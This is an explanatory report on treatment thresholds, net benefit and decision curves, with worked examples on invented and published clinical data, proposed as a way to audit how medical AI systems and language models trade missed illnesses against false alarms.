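# Treatment Thresholds and Decision Curves as a Way to Audit AI Error Tradeoffs

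## Background: two kinds of error and the weighting hidden in a decision rule

Treatment thresholds and decision curves come from clinical decision theory, the study of how doctors and patients can make good choices when a diagnosis is uncertain. A treatment threshold, or threshold probability, is the probability of illness at which acting and not acting are equally good; above it, one should act. A decision curve plots a prediction model's benefit, minus the harm from its false alarms, across a range of thresholds. Doctors have used thresholds since the 1970s, and statisticians have used decision curves since 2006. Both tools predate the language models (AI systems that generate text, such as ChatGPT) that now give medical advice, but they are relevant to these models because, like blood tests and clinicians, the models can miss an illness or raise a false alarm.

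Any system that recommends treatment, referral or further testing can miss people who are ill or raise false alarms about people who are well. For a given quality of prediction, reducing misses means accepting more false alarms. Any rule for when to act therefore implies how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case, even if nobody chose that number deliberately.

### The vocabulary of error

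Take a condition that a person either has or lacks, and an action (surgery, a biopsy, a trip to the emergency department) that a system either recommends or does not. Four outcomes are possible:

- a true positive: the person is ill and the system recommends action;
- a false positive: the person is well and the system recommends action anyway;
- a false negative: the person is ill and the system recommends nothing;
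- a true negative: the person is well and the system recommends nothing.

Prevalence is the share of people who are ill. Sensitivity, or the true-positive rate, is the share of ill people whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of well people whom it does not flag, and the false-positive rate is one minus specificity. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that sensitivity and specificity are both conditional on whether a person turns out to be ill, which nobody knows at the moment of decision. A doctor with a flagged patient wants the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are ill.

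Most prediction models give each patient a predicted probability between 0 and 100%. To turn that probability into a decision, someone has to pick a cutoff and act on everyone at or above it. The cutoff should equal the threshold probability, but it can be set elsewhere.

*Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the choice with a simplified test for glaucoma, an eye disease that raises the pressure of the fluid in the eye. Everyone with a pressure below 10 is healthy, everyone above 40 is ill, and the two groups overlap in between. A cutoff of 20 catches 90% of the people with glaucoma but also flags half of the healthy people. A cutoff of 35 flags almost none of the healthy people but misses more than half of the ill. A better test would shrink the overlap, but as long as some remains, moving the cutoff within it to reduce one kind of error increases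 the other.

### A thousand patients

This report uses the following invented example throughout. An AI predicts the probability that each of 1,000 patients has a certain illness. Follow-up shows that 100 of them were ill, a prevalence of 10%.

| AI's predicted probability | People | Ill | Well | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 60 | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| 20 to 50% | 90 | 27 | 63 | 30% |
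| 10 to 20% | 100 | 14 | 86 | 14% |
| 5 to 10% | 100 | 7 | 93 | 7% |
| under 5% | 650 | 7 | 643 | 1% |

Adding up the rows from the top down to a cutoff gives the result of acting at that cutoff. Accuracy, in the last column, is the share of all 1,000 patients the AI puts on the correct side of the cutoff.

| Cutoff | True positives | False positives | Ill people missed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
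|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 15 | 55 | 45% | 98.3% | 93.0% |
| 20% | 72 | 78 | 28 | 72% | 91.3% | 89.4% |
| 10% | 86 | 164 | 14 | 86% | 81.8% | 82.2% |
| 5% | 93 | 257 | 7 | 93% | 71.4% | 73.6% |

Lowering the cutoff from 50% to 20% finds 27 more ill people and adds 63 false alarms, a little over two for each extra case. Lowering it from 20% to 10% finds 14 more, with about six false alarms per case, and lowering it from 10% to 5% finds 7 more, with about thirteen per case. A hospital that acted on everyone would find the last 7 cases but add 643 false alarms, about 92 per case.

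The counts alone cannot determine where to set the cutoff. If acting means running a second test on blood already in the laboratory, 257 false alarms may be acceptable, but even 15 may be hard to defend if it means opening the abdomen. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) illustrates the same problem with a new cancer test that spares 25 people an unnecessary biopsy but misses three cancers that the old test would have found. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad an unnecessary biopsy is compared with a late diagnosis. The choice of cutoff can be expressed as a weighting of the two errors. Acting at a probability of 10% amounts to treating a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm, as the next section explains.

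People move cutoffs from one use to another without redoing this reasoning. Swets and colleagues describe how the cutoffs on early HIV antibody tests came from screening donated blood, where a false positive wastes a pint of good blood. Laboratories then kept the same cutoffs when they began to test people, for whom a false positive means alarm and further testing. They also used the same cutoffs for low-risk donors and visitors to methadone clinics, although the two groups had enormously different infection rates.

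A sensitivity figure therefore means little without its cutoff. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) write in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* that there is no such thing as "the" sensitivity of a risk model. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In their data, ADNEX has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 70% at a cutoff of 10%. Raising the cutoff to 50% lowers the sensitivity to 76% and raises the specificity to 90%.

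### Discrimination and calibration

Two properties of a prediction model do not depend on any choice of cutoff, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

Discrimination is how well the model ranks people who have the condition above people who do not. It is usually shown with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true-positive rate (the share of ill people flagged) against the false-positive rate (the share of well people flagged) for every possible cutoff. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the AI flags nobody, to the top right, where it flags everyone. In the example, the 50% cutoff flags 45% of the ill and 1.7% of the well. Progressively lower cutoffs flag 72% and 8.7%, 86% and 18.2%, and 93% and 28.6%. A system in use sits at one point on this curve, called its operating point.

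The area under the curve (AUC or AUROC) summarizes the ranking as one number, the probability that a randomly chosen ill person has a higher score than a randomly chosen well person. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For the 1,000 patients, the AUC is about 0.90, counting two people in the same row as a tie. It is the same whichever cutoff the hospital picks.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 of the patients it gives a 30% chance of being ill are ill. The AI in the example does well on calibration too, since the share of ill people in each row falls within the range it predicted, although five broad rows allow only a rough check.

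A model can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. If a software fault halved every probability in the example, the order of the patients and the AUC of 0.90 would stay the same. But a 10% cutoff would now pick out only the patients who used to score 20% or more. The AI would miss 28 ill people instead of 14, even though nobody had changed the cutoff or decided that missed cases matter less.

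Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe a similar real case in *Calibration*. Two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease were compared on two million British patients. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had a marginally better AUC of 0.776 but overestimated the risk. At the traditional cutoff of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Anyone choosing by AUC would have picked NICE Framingham, which selects nearly twice as many men.

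### Why accuracy and AUC leave the trade-off open

Judged by accuracy, the best cutoff in the example is 50%, where the AI classifies 93% of patients correctly but misses more than half of the ill. A rule of never acting on anyone would be correct for 90%, because 90% of the patients are well, and so would score higher than the 20% cutoff, which finds 72 of the 100 cases. This happens because accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, state that maximising accuracy is exactly equivalent to minimising the total harm from errors if both kinds are assumed to be equally harmful. Few people in medicine would accept that assumption on reflection, yet much of the field measures accuracy. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences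 in 2024. Accuracy was the most common metric at the machine-learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT, while AUC was the most common at the health conference CHIL.

AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though a woman almost certain to have cancer would then fall below any sensible cutoff. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, who give this example, conclude that no AUC is high enough to earn a model the label "useful". They still recommend reporting AUC and reject the charge that it is misleading, because it measures discrimination and was never meant to reflect the harm errors do. Flores and colleagues are more critical. Drawing on earlier work by the statistician David Hand, they show that for a calibrated model, AUC amounts to an average of the harm from errors over many cutoffs,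 with the model's own scores determining how much each cutoff counts. On this reading, an evaluator who ranks models by AUC as if it measured the harm from decisions lets each model's scores determine how misses are weighed against false alarms. The two positions are compatible, since AUC is a sound measure of ranking and becomes a problem when people use it to judge decisions.

Requiring a minimum sensitivity has the same problem. The rule "We must find at least 90% of cases" sets no limit on the false alarms accepted in return. The cutoff needed to meet it depends on how good the model is and whom it serves, even though the rule sounds like a statement of values. Of the four cutoffs in the example, only the 5% cutoff meets the rule, and it produces 257 false alarms. A weaker model would need an even lower cutoff.

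### Who sets the operating point

Breast cancer screening shows how such choices arise when AI enters a clinic, though human readers already face the trade-off. In the Dutch study *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, 21 radiologists scored 40,829 screening mammograms for suspicion of cancer, 315 of them from women with cancer. Their AUC was 0.91, and they recalled 2.33% of the women. The study found that moving the operating point would either lose a substantial number of cancers or bring "relatively little" gain, a judgment that depends on how many needless recalls a detected cancer is worth.

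Vendors of commercial AI often have a large say in where the cutoff is set. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* covers twelve studies of nine products, and all but one of the studies used either the vendor's default operating point or a cutoff fixed in advance. In a British study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 cases from each of two screening centres to choose a cutoff that suited the local recall rate, as it would before a real installation. Matching that rate probably preserves, roughly, the balance between errors that the centre's radiologists had already struck, but it does not show that anyone had examined that balance. A hospital can still ask for the cutoff and change it.

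A language model has no such dial. Someone describes symptoms, asks whether to go to the emergency department, and gets a yes or a no. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, argue that these answers still trade off missed emergencies against needless visits, and that there is "little reason to expect" the trade-off to match what clinicians, patients or health care organisations want. The way these models are trained gives this some support. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, describe where human values enter a clinical model, from the choice of data to the people who rate its answers. About 40 contractors rated the answers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on such ratings. The resulting weighting of the two errors may not be one that any clinician chose.

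### The audit question

Thresholds and decision curves might help to check whether an AI acts on a weighting of errors that the people concerned accept.

Whether an AI weighs errors as its users would is a separate question from whether it is accurate. Two systems could give the same 1,000 patients identical probabilities of illness, but one might act at 50% and the other at 5%. Their discrimination and calibration would be identical, so an evaluator who tested only their predictions would have no reason to prefer either. Yet the system that acts at 50% misses 55 ill people, while the one that acts at 5% misses 7 and acts on 257 healthy people. A system may also weigh the errors just as its users would and still do harm because its probabilities are wrong.

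Telling these cases apart matters because the remedies differ. A chatbot that fails to send an emergency to hospital, as a consumer health chatbot did in tests in early 2026, may have failed to recognise the emergency, or may have recognised a sizeable risk and not acted on it. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues observe that a model that cannot recognise emergencies needs better diagnostic ability, whereas one that weighs the errors badly needs explicit priorities. A companion paper, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), examines how a model trusted with diagnoses weighs false negatives against false positives, and tries to infer that weighting from the model's decisions.

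The people concerned may weigh the same errors differently. Yu and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy who is short for his age, though not abnormally so, and whose doctor must decide whether to prescribe growth hormone. The boy may think two extra centimetres are worth years of daily injections. His doctor may weigh rare side effects against a probable gain of little or nothing, and the insurer may have a different view from either of them. They could disagree in this way even if they agreed on every probability. Auditors therefore have to name whose weighting they take as the standard, and they may find a range of weightings instead of a single number.

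We currently have little to compare an AI's behaviour with and no settled way to report it. A symposium on responsible AI in health care recently proposed "Values In the Model" labels, which would disclose the clinical values built into an AI's recommendations, but Basu (2026) noted that no empirical data existed to fill them in. To report the balance between misses and false alarms on such a label, we would need to measure both what the AI does and what people accept in the same unit, which could be the threshold probability.

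## The treatment threshold: how benefit and harm fix the point of action

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the threshold probability to medicine in 1975, in a cost-benefit analysis of treatment decisions. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, describe it as apparently the first formal analysis of its kind in medicine. Pauker and Kassirer considered a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient, does not know whether the patient is ill, and has no further tests to order. They showed that the right choice depends on the probability of illness and on how much treatment helps the ill compared with how much it harms the well.

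### From four outcomes to one probability

Pauker and Kassirer assigned each of the four possible outcomes a utility, a number for how good that outcome is. Here is an invented set, on a scale where 100 means being well and left alone:

| | Patient is ill | Patient is well |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor treats | 80 | 98 |
| Doctor does not treat | 62 | 100 |

Treatment raises the utility of an ill patient from 62 to 80, so its benefit, B, is 18. It lowers the utility of a well patient from 100 to 98, so its harm, H, is 2. B is net of side effects, because ill patients suffer them too.

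Let p be the probability that the patient is ill. Treating brings a gain of B with probability p and a loss of H with probability 1 − p. The two options are equally good when the expected gain equals the expected loss, pB = (1 − p)H. Solving for p gives the threshold, t:

t = H / (H + B)

With these utilities, t is 2/20, or 10%, and at that probability both options have an average utility of 96.2. If a patient has a 20% chance of being ill, treating averages 94.4 and not treating averages 92.4, so the doctor should treat. At 5%, treating averages 97.1 and not treating averages 98.1, so the doctor should not treat.

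The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H. Here B = 9H, and any other utilities with that ratio would also give 10%. A patient whose case is missed loses the benefit B, and a false alarm causes harm H, so B/H is the error weighting. Rearranging the formula gives B/H = (1 − t)/t. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

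Prevalence does not appear in the formula, so it affects how many patients fall above the threshold but not where the threshold lies. Among the 1,000 patients of the running example, the group with predicted probabilities of 10 to 20% contains 14 ill people and 86 well ones. At a benefit-to-harm ratio of 9 to 1, treating them all brings 14 × 9 = 126 units of benefit and 86 of harm. The group at 5 to 10% contains 7 ill people and 93 well ones, and treating them would bring 63 units of benefit and 93 of harm. The doctor should treat the first group but not the second, as the 10% threshold implies.

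### When a test is available

Often the doctor can order a test first. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer extended the model to include this option, which gives it two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the testing threshold, and should treat without testing above the test-treatment threshold. Between them, the doctor should test, and treat only if the result is positive.

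Both thresholds come from the same formula, harm divided by harm plus benefit, each applied to a different pair of options. Suppose that H = 1 and B = 9, and that a test has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The test itself also does harm, such as the complications of a biopsy, equal to 0.05 on the same scale.

Start with testing against doing nothing. Testing a well person leads to needless treatment if the result is falsely positive, and it always carries the test risk, so the harm is 0.2 × 1 + 0.05 = 0.25. Testing an ill person helps if the test finds the illness, again minus the test risk, so the benefit is 0.9 × 9 − 0.05 = 8.05. When these two are added, the test risk cancels out:

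testing threshold = (false-positive rate × H + test risk) / (false-positive rate × H + sensitivity × B) = 0.25 / 8.3 ≈ 3%

Now compare treating at once with testing first. A well person loses by immediate treatment if the test would have cleared them, but avoids the test risk, so the harm is 0.8 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.75. An ill person gains if the test would have missed the illness, and avoids the test risk as well, so the benefit is 0.1 × 9 + 0.05 = 0.95:

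test-treatment threshold = (specificity × H − test risk) / (specificity × H + false-negative rate × B) = 0.75 / 1.7 ≈ 44%

Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, reaches the same formulas by setting the expected costs of each pair of options equal. Those costs, for one patient in each zone and in units of one needless treatment, are:

| Probability of illness | Withhold treatment | Test and follow the result | Treat at once |
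|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **0.09** | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 1.80 | **0.39** | 0.80 |
| 60% | 5.40 | 0.67 | **0.40** |

At a pretest probability of 1%, a positive result would probably be a false alarm. At 60%, the test could not change the decision, because even a negative result would leave the patient with a probability of about 16%, above the 10% treatment threshold. At 20%, the test can change the decision, because a positive result raises the probability to about 53% and a negative one lowers it to about 3%.

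If the test carried no risk, the thresholds would be 2.4% and 47%. A positive result raises a patient's probability of disease from 2.4% to 10%, the original threshold, and a negative result lowers it from 47% to 10%. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* notes that one can derive both thresholds this way from the original threshold and the test's accuracy. Test risk narrows the range between the two thresholds from both ends, and in this example a risk above 0.63 would eliminate it.

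This makes it easy to misread a system's values. Suppose one AI refers patients for this test once the probability of illness reaches 3%, and another recommends treatment without a test only once it reaches 44%. An auditor who put those thresholds into (1 − t)/t might conclude that the first AI treats a missed case as 32 times as bad as a false alarm, and the second as only 1.3 times as bad. But both could be using the same 9-to-1 weighting of untreated illness against needless treatment, because the 32-to-1 ratio is the correct weighting only for a missed chance to test against a needless test.

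### What the model assumes

About 25 years after the 1975 paper, Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi listed its main simplifications in a commentary, *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*: the patient either has one particular illness or does not, an effective treatment exists, and the treatment does the same harm to the ill and the well.

The model also rests on expected utility, the rule of multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability, adding up the results for each option, and choosing the option with the highest total. Under this rule, a 1% chance of a disaster counts exactly one hundredth as much as a certain disaster. *Rational decision making in medicine* defends expected utility on the ground that no other known theory of choice meets all the mathematical axioms of rationality. One of those axioms requires that a person can rank every possible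 result of a decision, which Gouvernet and colleagues think is not always easy. They also point out that people understand probabilities poorly and have difficulty measuring utilities. So expected utility may be a good standard for a decision even though its inputs are unreliable.

Setting the threshold requires knowing B and H, and B depends on how often the treatment works. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) extends the model to treatments that sometimes fail. As a simple example, suppose a cure has a benefit of 10 and side effects do a harm of 1 to everyone treated. If the treatment always works, B is 10 − 1 = 9 and the threshold is 10%. If it works for only half of ill patients, B falls to 5 − 1 = 4 and the threshold doubles to 20%. Two doctors who act at 10% and 20% might therefore agree about how bad each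 outcome is but disagree about how often the drug works.

The threshold rule also requires the probability of illness to be correct. Dominitz and Manski study what happens when a planner applies the rule to estimated probabilities as if they were correct. They judge each combination of prediction model and threshold by the largest expected loss of welfare it could cause across all the situations the planner considers possible. If the prediction model has the wrong form, the threshold that would be best with correct probabilities may no longer be best. An unusual threshold can therefore be a sensible correction for inaccurate probabilities, even when the planner weighs the two errors in an ordinary way.

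### When the illness is the event to be prevented

Pauker and Kassirer's formula fits a patient who may already have pneumonia, because antibiotics can change the course of the illness but not whether the patient has it. Much of medicine instead aims to prevent illness. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, sets out the two cases separately. If treatment leaves the probability of illness unchanged but makes the illness milder, the threshold is H/(H + B). If treatment always prevents the illness, the threshold is the harm of treating someone who would have stayed well, divided by the full loss the illness would cause. With the utilities in the first table, that is (100 − 98)/(100 − 62), or about 5%. This is half the earlier figure because preventing an illness is worth more than making it milder.

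Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, argue that people who apply the 1975 formula to prevention often count outcomes twice. Their example is the drug rivaroxaban, which prevents blood clots but causes bleeding. In a trial with patients who had already had one clot, 7.1% of those on placebo had another, against 1.3% of those on the drug, a relative reduction of 81.2%. The drug raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. Counting a bleed as exactly as bad as a clot, Djulbegovic and colleagues first work out the threshold in the usual way:

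4.8% / (0.812 × 7.1%) ≈ 83%

A doctor would apparently have to be 83% sure of the disease before prescribing the drug, which no guideline recommends. Djulbegovic and colleagues trace the absurd result to the new clot, which enters the calculation once as the disease whose probability the doctor estimates and again as the outcome that determines the benefit. They propose to treat the disease as certain, since all these patients have a known tendency to form clots, and to ask how high the risk of another clot must be:

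threshold for the outcome = H / relative risk reduction = 4.8% / 0.812 ≈ 5.9%

The 7.1% risk in the placebo group lies above this, so the drug is worth taking.

The two figures refer to different probabilities. If having the tendency to form clots means a 7.1% risk of another one, 83% is a reasonable threshold for how sure a doctor must be that someone has the tendency. Patients in the trial had it with 100% probability, which is above 83%, so the advice is the same. It is a mistake to compare the 7.1% risk of a new clot with the 83% threshold. The original formula even gives 5.9% directly, provided that "ill" means "would have another clot without treatment" and B is net of bleeding. Measured in clots, H is then 0.048 and B is 0.812 − 0.048, so H/(H + B) is 0.048/0.812. The objection is a good one against a common misuse of the model, but it doesn't invalidate the formula.

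The label matters a great deal in an audit. A threshold of 83% implies that a false alarm is five times as bad as a miss, while a threshold of 5.9% implies that a miss is 16 times as bad as a false alarm. An auditor who asks an AI for "the probability of a clot" without specifying a past or future clot could get the weighting backwards.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also account for the patient's values by multiplying H by how bad the patient considers a bleed relative to a clot. Most patients consider a bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold from 5.9% to 4.4%. Someone who would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot has a threshold of 0.3%.

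### Regret and intuition

Doctors often act at probabilities far from the threshold the formula gives. *Dual processing model of medical decision-making* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2012), which Pauker co-wrote, gives the example of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. On the paper's more pessimistic figures, anticoagulants lower the death rate from 25% to 7.5%, a benefit of 17.5 percentage points, and cause life-threatening bleeding in 5% of patients. The threshold is therefore 5/(5 + 17.5), or 22%. Yet the paper reports that most experts recommend anticoagulants only when the probability of an embolism exceeds 95%.

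Regret is one possible explanation. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2010) defines regret as the difference in utility between what happened and what would have happened under the action that was right in hindsight. A doctor who fails to treat an ill patient regrets losing B, and one who treats a well patient regrets causing H. Minimising expected regret therefore gives H/(H + B) again. The threshold moves only if the doctor's regrets are out of proportion to the medical benefit and harm. A doctor who rates the regret of failing to treat at 60 out of 100 and the regret of treating needlessly at 30 has a threshold of 30/90, or 33%, regardless of the benefit and harm measured in trials of the drug.

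Fujii and Osaki (2018), in *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions*, add a term to each outcome for regret, or for rejoicing at having chosen well. They drop the assumption that regret grows in proportion to the loss and give large differences disproportionate weight. If the benefit of treatment exceeds its harm, regret lowers the threshold, because failing to treat an ill patient is the larger mistake. In their example, the benefit B is 0.45 and the harm H is 0.2. Without regret the threshold is 31%, so a person with a 25% chance of serious illness should stay at home. With fairly strong regret the threshold falls to 20%, and the same person should see a doctor. This could help explain overtreatment, but it makes the embolism example more puzzling, because the experts' threshold there is higher than the formula's even though the benefit exceeds the harm.

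The dual-process model of Djulbegovic and colleagues can move the threshold either way. It draws on the psychological theory that people decide partly by deliberation and partly by fast, emotional intuition. In the model, deliberation follows expected utility. Intuition works with felt benefit and felt harm, measured as regret, and ignores how probable the illness is, counting "ill" and "well" as equally likely. If γ (gamma) is the weight of intuition, from 0 to 1, the threshold becomes:

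dual-process threshold = t + [γ / (2(1 − γ))] × (felt harm − felt benefit) / (H + B)

When γ is 0, this is the 1975 threshold, which is 10% for H = 1 and B = 9. When γ is 0.5, the threshold rises to 20% if the felt harm exceeds the felt benefit by 2, and falls to 5% if the felt benefit exceeds the felt harm by 1.

Recent experience can shift these feelings. For one group of patients with acute leukaemia, a stem cell transplant from a donor raises leukaemia-free survival by 12 percentage points and treatment-related deaths by 16. The expected-utility threshold for recommending a transplant is a 57% probability of relapse. A doctor whose last transplant patient died may feel that the harm is twice what the studies report. If the weight on intuition, γ, is more than about 55%, that doctor's threshold passes 100%, so the doctor never recommends a transplant. A colleague who feels that the harm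 is half the reported figure will recommend a transplant to every patient if γ exceeds 89%.

In *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015) add a test to this model. A doctor who intuitively dreads the test has a higher testing threshold and a lower test-treatment threshold, and so tests fewer people. In the model, a doctor who relies only on intuition never tests, because a test is useful only to someone who pays attention to probabilities.

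The dual-process model is flexible enough to fit both overtreatment and undertreatment, which is also its weakness. Djulbegovic and colleagues reproduce the experts' caution about embolism by assuming that felt harm exceeds felt benefit by 10 percentage points and that γ is 0.77, which gives a threshold of 97%. Raising γ to 0.78 pushes the threshold above 100%. Nobody had measured γ or the difference between felt harm and felt benefit. Djulbegovic and colleagues call the model semi-quantitative and ask for experiments, and researchers have since carried out some of them.

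Even so, the dual-process model shows why it is hard to infer values from behaviour. The 1975 formula implies that a doctor who gives anticoagulants only when the probability of embolism is above 95% considers a needless prescription 19 times as bad as a missed embolism. Under the dual-process model, the same doctor could believe on reflection that a missed embolism is 3.5 times as bad as a needless prescription, but still wait for 95% because they remember a patient who bled.

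## Net benefit and the decision curve

A threshold settles what to do for one patient. To judge an AI's decisions over many patients, we can add up what those patients gain and lose. With the benefit B and harm H of the previous section, each true positive gains B and each false positive loses H, so the average result for n patients is:

(true positives × B − false positives × H) / n

*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces this formula to Peirce (the nineteenth-century American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce), and calls B the profit and H the loss. Dividing by B puts the result in units of one true positive. Since H/B equals t/(1 − t), only the threshold t then remains, and the result is the net benefit:

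net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t)

*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) turned this into a method for evaluating prediction models. A traditional decision analysis of prostate biopsy would need separate data on the costs and harms of biopsies and on what happens to men whose cancer goes undiagnosed. Net benefit can be calculated from just the model's predictions, the patients' outcomes and a threshold.

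### Net cases per thousand

At a threshold of 10%, a false positive counts for one ninth as much as a true positive. In the example of 1,000 patients, the AI with a cutoff of 10% finds 86 ill people and produces 164 false positives, so its net benefit is 0.086 − 0.164/9 = 0.0678. Treating everyone gives 100 true positives and 900 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.1 − 0.9/9 = 0. Treating no one always has a net benefit of 0.

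A net benefit of 0.0678 means that using the AI is as good as finding 68 ill people in every 1,000 with no false alarms. The AI finds 86, but its false alarms cancel out the value of finding 18 of them.

At a threshold of 5%, with the AI's cutoff also at 5%, the same calculation gives a net benefit of 0.0795 for the AI and 0.0526 for treating everyone, or about 79 and 53 net cases per 1,000. At 20%, the AI has a net benefit of 0.0525, or about 53 net cases per 1,000, while treating everyone has a net benefit of −0.125 and so does more harm than good.

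The AI's net benefit exceeds that of treating everyone, and we can also express this difference as false alarms avoided by multiplying it by (1 − t)/t. At the 10% threshold this gives 0.0678 × 9 = 0.61, equivalent to 610 fewer false alarms per 1,000 patients with no additional missed cases. The AI actually avoids 736 false alarms and misses 14 people, but because each missed case counts as much as nine false alarms, those 14 misses offset 126 of the 736.

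A urologist can also use net benefit to decide whether to use the cancer test from the start of this report, which spares 25 people an unnecessary biopsy but misses three cancers. Vickers and colleagues (2016) imagine 100 men, 25 of whom have high-grade prostate cancer. A urologist who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%. At that threshold, biopsying every man has a net benefit of 0.167 and following the test has 0.164, so the urologist should ignore the test. The two options have equal net benefit at a threshold of about 11%, where one missed cancer is as bad as 25/3, or about 8.3, unnecessary biopsies. Anyone with a higher threshold should use the test.

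### Drawing the curve

A decision curve repeats this calculation over a range of thresholds. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, set out the steps:

1. Choose a threshold, t.
2. Classify everyone with a predicted probability of t or more as positive.
3. Count the true positives and false positives.
4. Calculate the net benefit.
5. Repeat for other values of t.
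6. Do the same for every other model under comparison and for treating everyone.

The plot has t on the horizontal axis and net benefit on the vertical axis, with a flat line at zero for treating no one. For people who hold a given threshold, the best strategy is the one whose curve is highest at that threshold.

Vickers and Elkin first applied the method to models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles, two glands behind the bladder. The curves showed at which thresholds a model was useful, how large the benefit was, and which of several models was best.

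The 2008 paper gives figures for a related decision, whether to biopsy a man with a raised level of PSA, a blood protein that can indicate prostate cancer. Of 740 such men, 192 had cancer. Using a statistical model to select men for biopsy was better than biopsying all of them at thresholds above about 10%, and better than biopsying none at thresholds up to about 90%. Vickers and colleagues thought that most men's thresholds would lie between 10 and 40%, since a threshold of 50% would mean that an unnecessary biopsy was as bad as a missed cancer. The model had the highest net benefit across that whole range, so they could recommend it without choosing a single threshold.

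A decision curve can also show that a model isn't worth using. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of two other models for prostate biopsy. One had a higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated, so it was unclear whether doctors should use either. The decision curve showed that neither was better than biopsying every man with a raised PSA unless the threshold was above 30%, and few men would require a risk of cancer that high before having a biopsy.

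If a model relies on an unpleasant or expensive test, its net benefit should be reduced to reflect that. Vickers and colleagues (2016) suggest asking how many of these tests a doctor would be willing to do to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 30 MRI scans, the burden of each scan counts as 1/30 of a true positive, and the model's net benefit falls by 0.033 at every threshold.

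### The weighting is an input

Step 2 uses t as the AI's cutoff, and step 4 uses the same t to weigh its errors, so the cutoff and the weighting change together along the curve. The next table varies the cutoff and the threshold separately. Each row is a cutoff the AI could use, each column is a threshold that patients or doctors might hold, and the entries are net cases per 1,000 patients.

| | t = 5% | t = 10% | t = 20% | t = 50% |
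|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with 5% cutoff | **79.5** | 64.4 | 28.8 | −164.0 |
| AI with 10% cutoff | 77.4 | **67.8** | 45.0 | −78.0 |
| AI with 20% cutoff | 67.9 | 63.3 | **52.5** | −6.0 |
| AI with 50% cutoff | 44.2 | 43.3 | 41.3 | **30.0** |
| Treat all | 52.6 | 0.0 | −125.0 | −800.0 |
| Treat none | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The AI's decision curve plots only the bold entries. Each is the highest number in its column because this AI is well calibrated, and the best cutoff for a well-calibrated model is equal to the threshold.

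Most systems in use run at a single cutoff. Suppose a hospital's doctors have a threshold of 10%, but the vendor has set the AI's cutoff at 50%. The decision curve in the vendor's brochure would show 67.8 net cases at the doctors' threshold, but the hospital would get 43.3. For doctors with a threshold of 5%, the curve would show the AI doing much better than treating everyone, but the AI as installed would do worse (44.2 net cases against 52.6).

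A decision curve shows whether a model's probabilities would help people who weigh errors in a given way and set the cutoff to match. The weighting is an input, so a high curve isn't evidence that the AI acts on it. To evaluate the AI as it runs, an auditor has to keep its actual decisions fixed and read along a row of the table instead of down the diagonal. This is the only option if the system outputs just a yes or a no. Someone still has to supply the threshold from outside the system.

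The method also assumes that people follow the threshold they chose. Vickers and colleagues (2016) mention an anxious doctor who recommends a biopsy even though the predicted risk is low. For such a doctor, the curve overstates what the model would achieve.

### When a model beats the default strategies

In *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, Hoessly (2026) gives a simple rule for reading the curve. Using a model is better than treating no one when the share of ill people among those it flags is above t, and better than treating everyone when the share among those it does not flag is below t.

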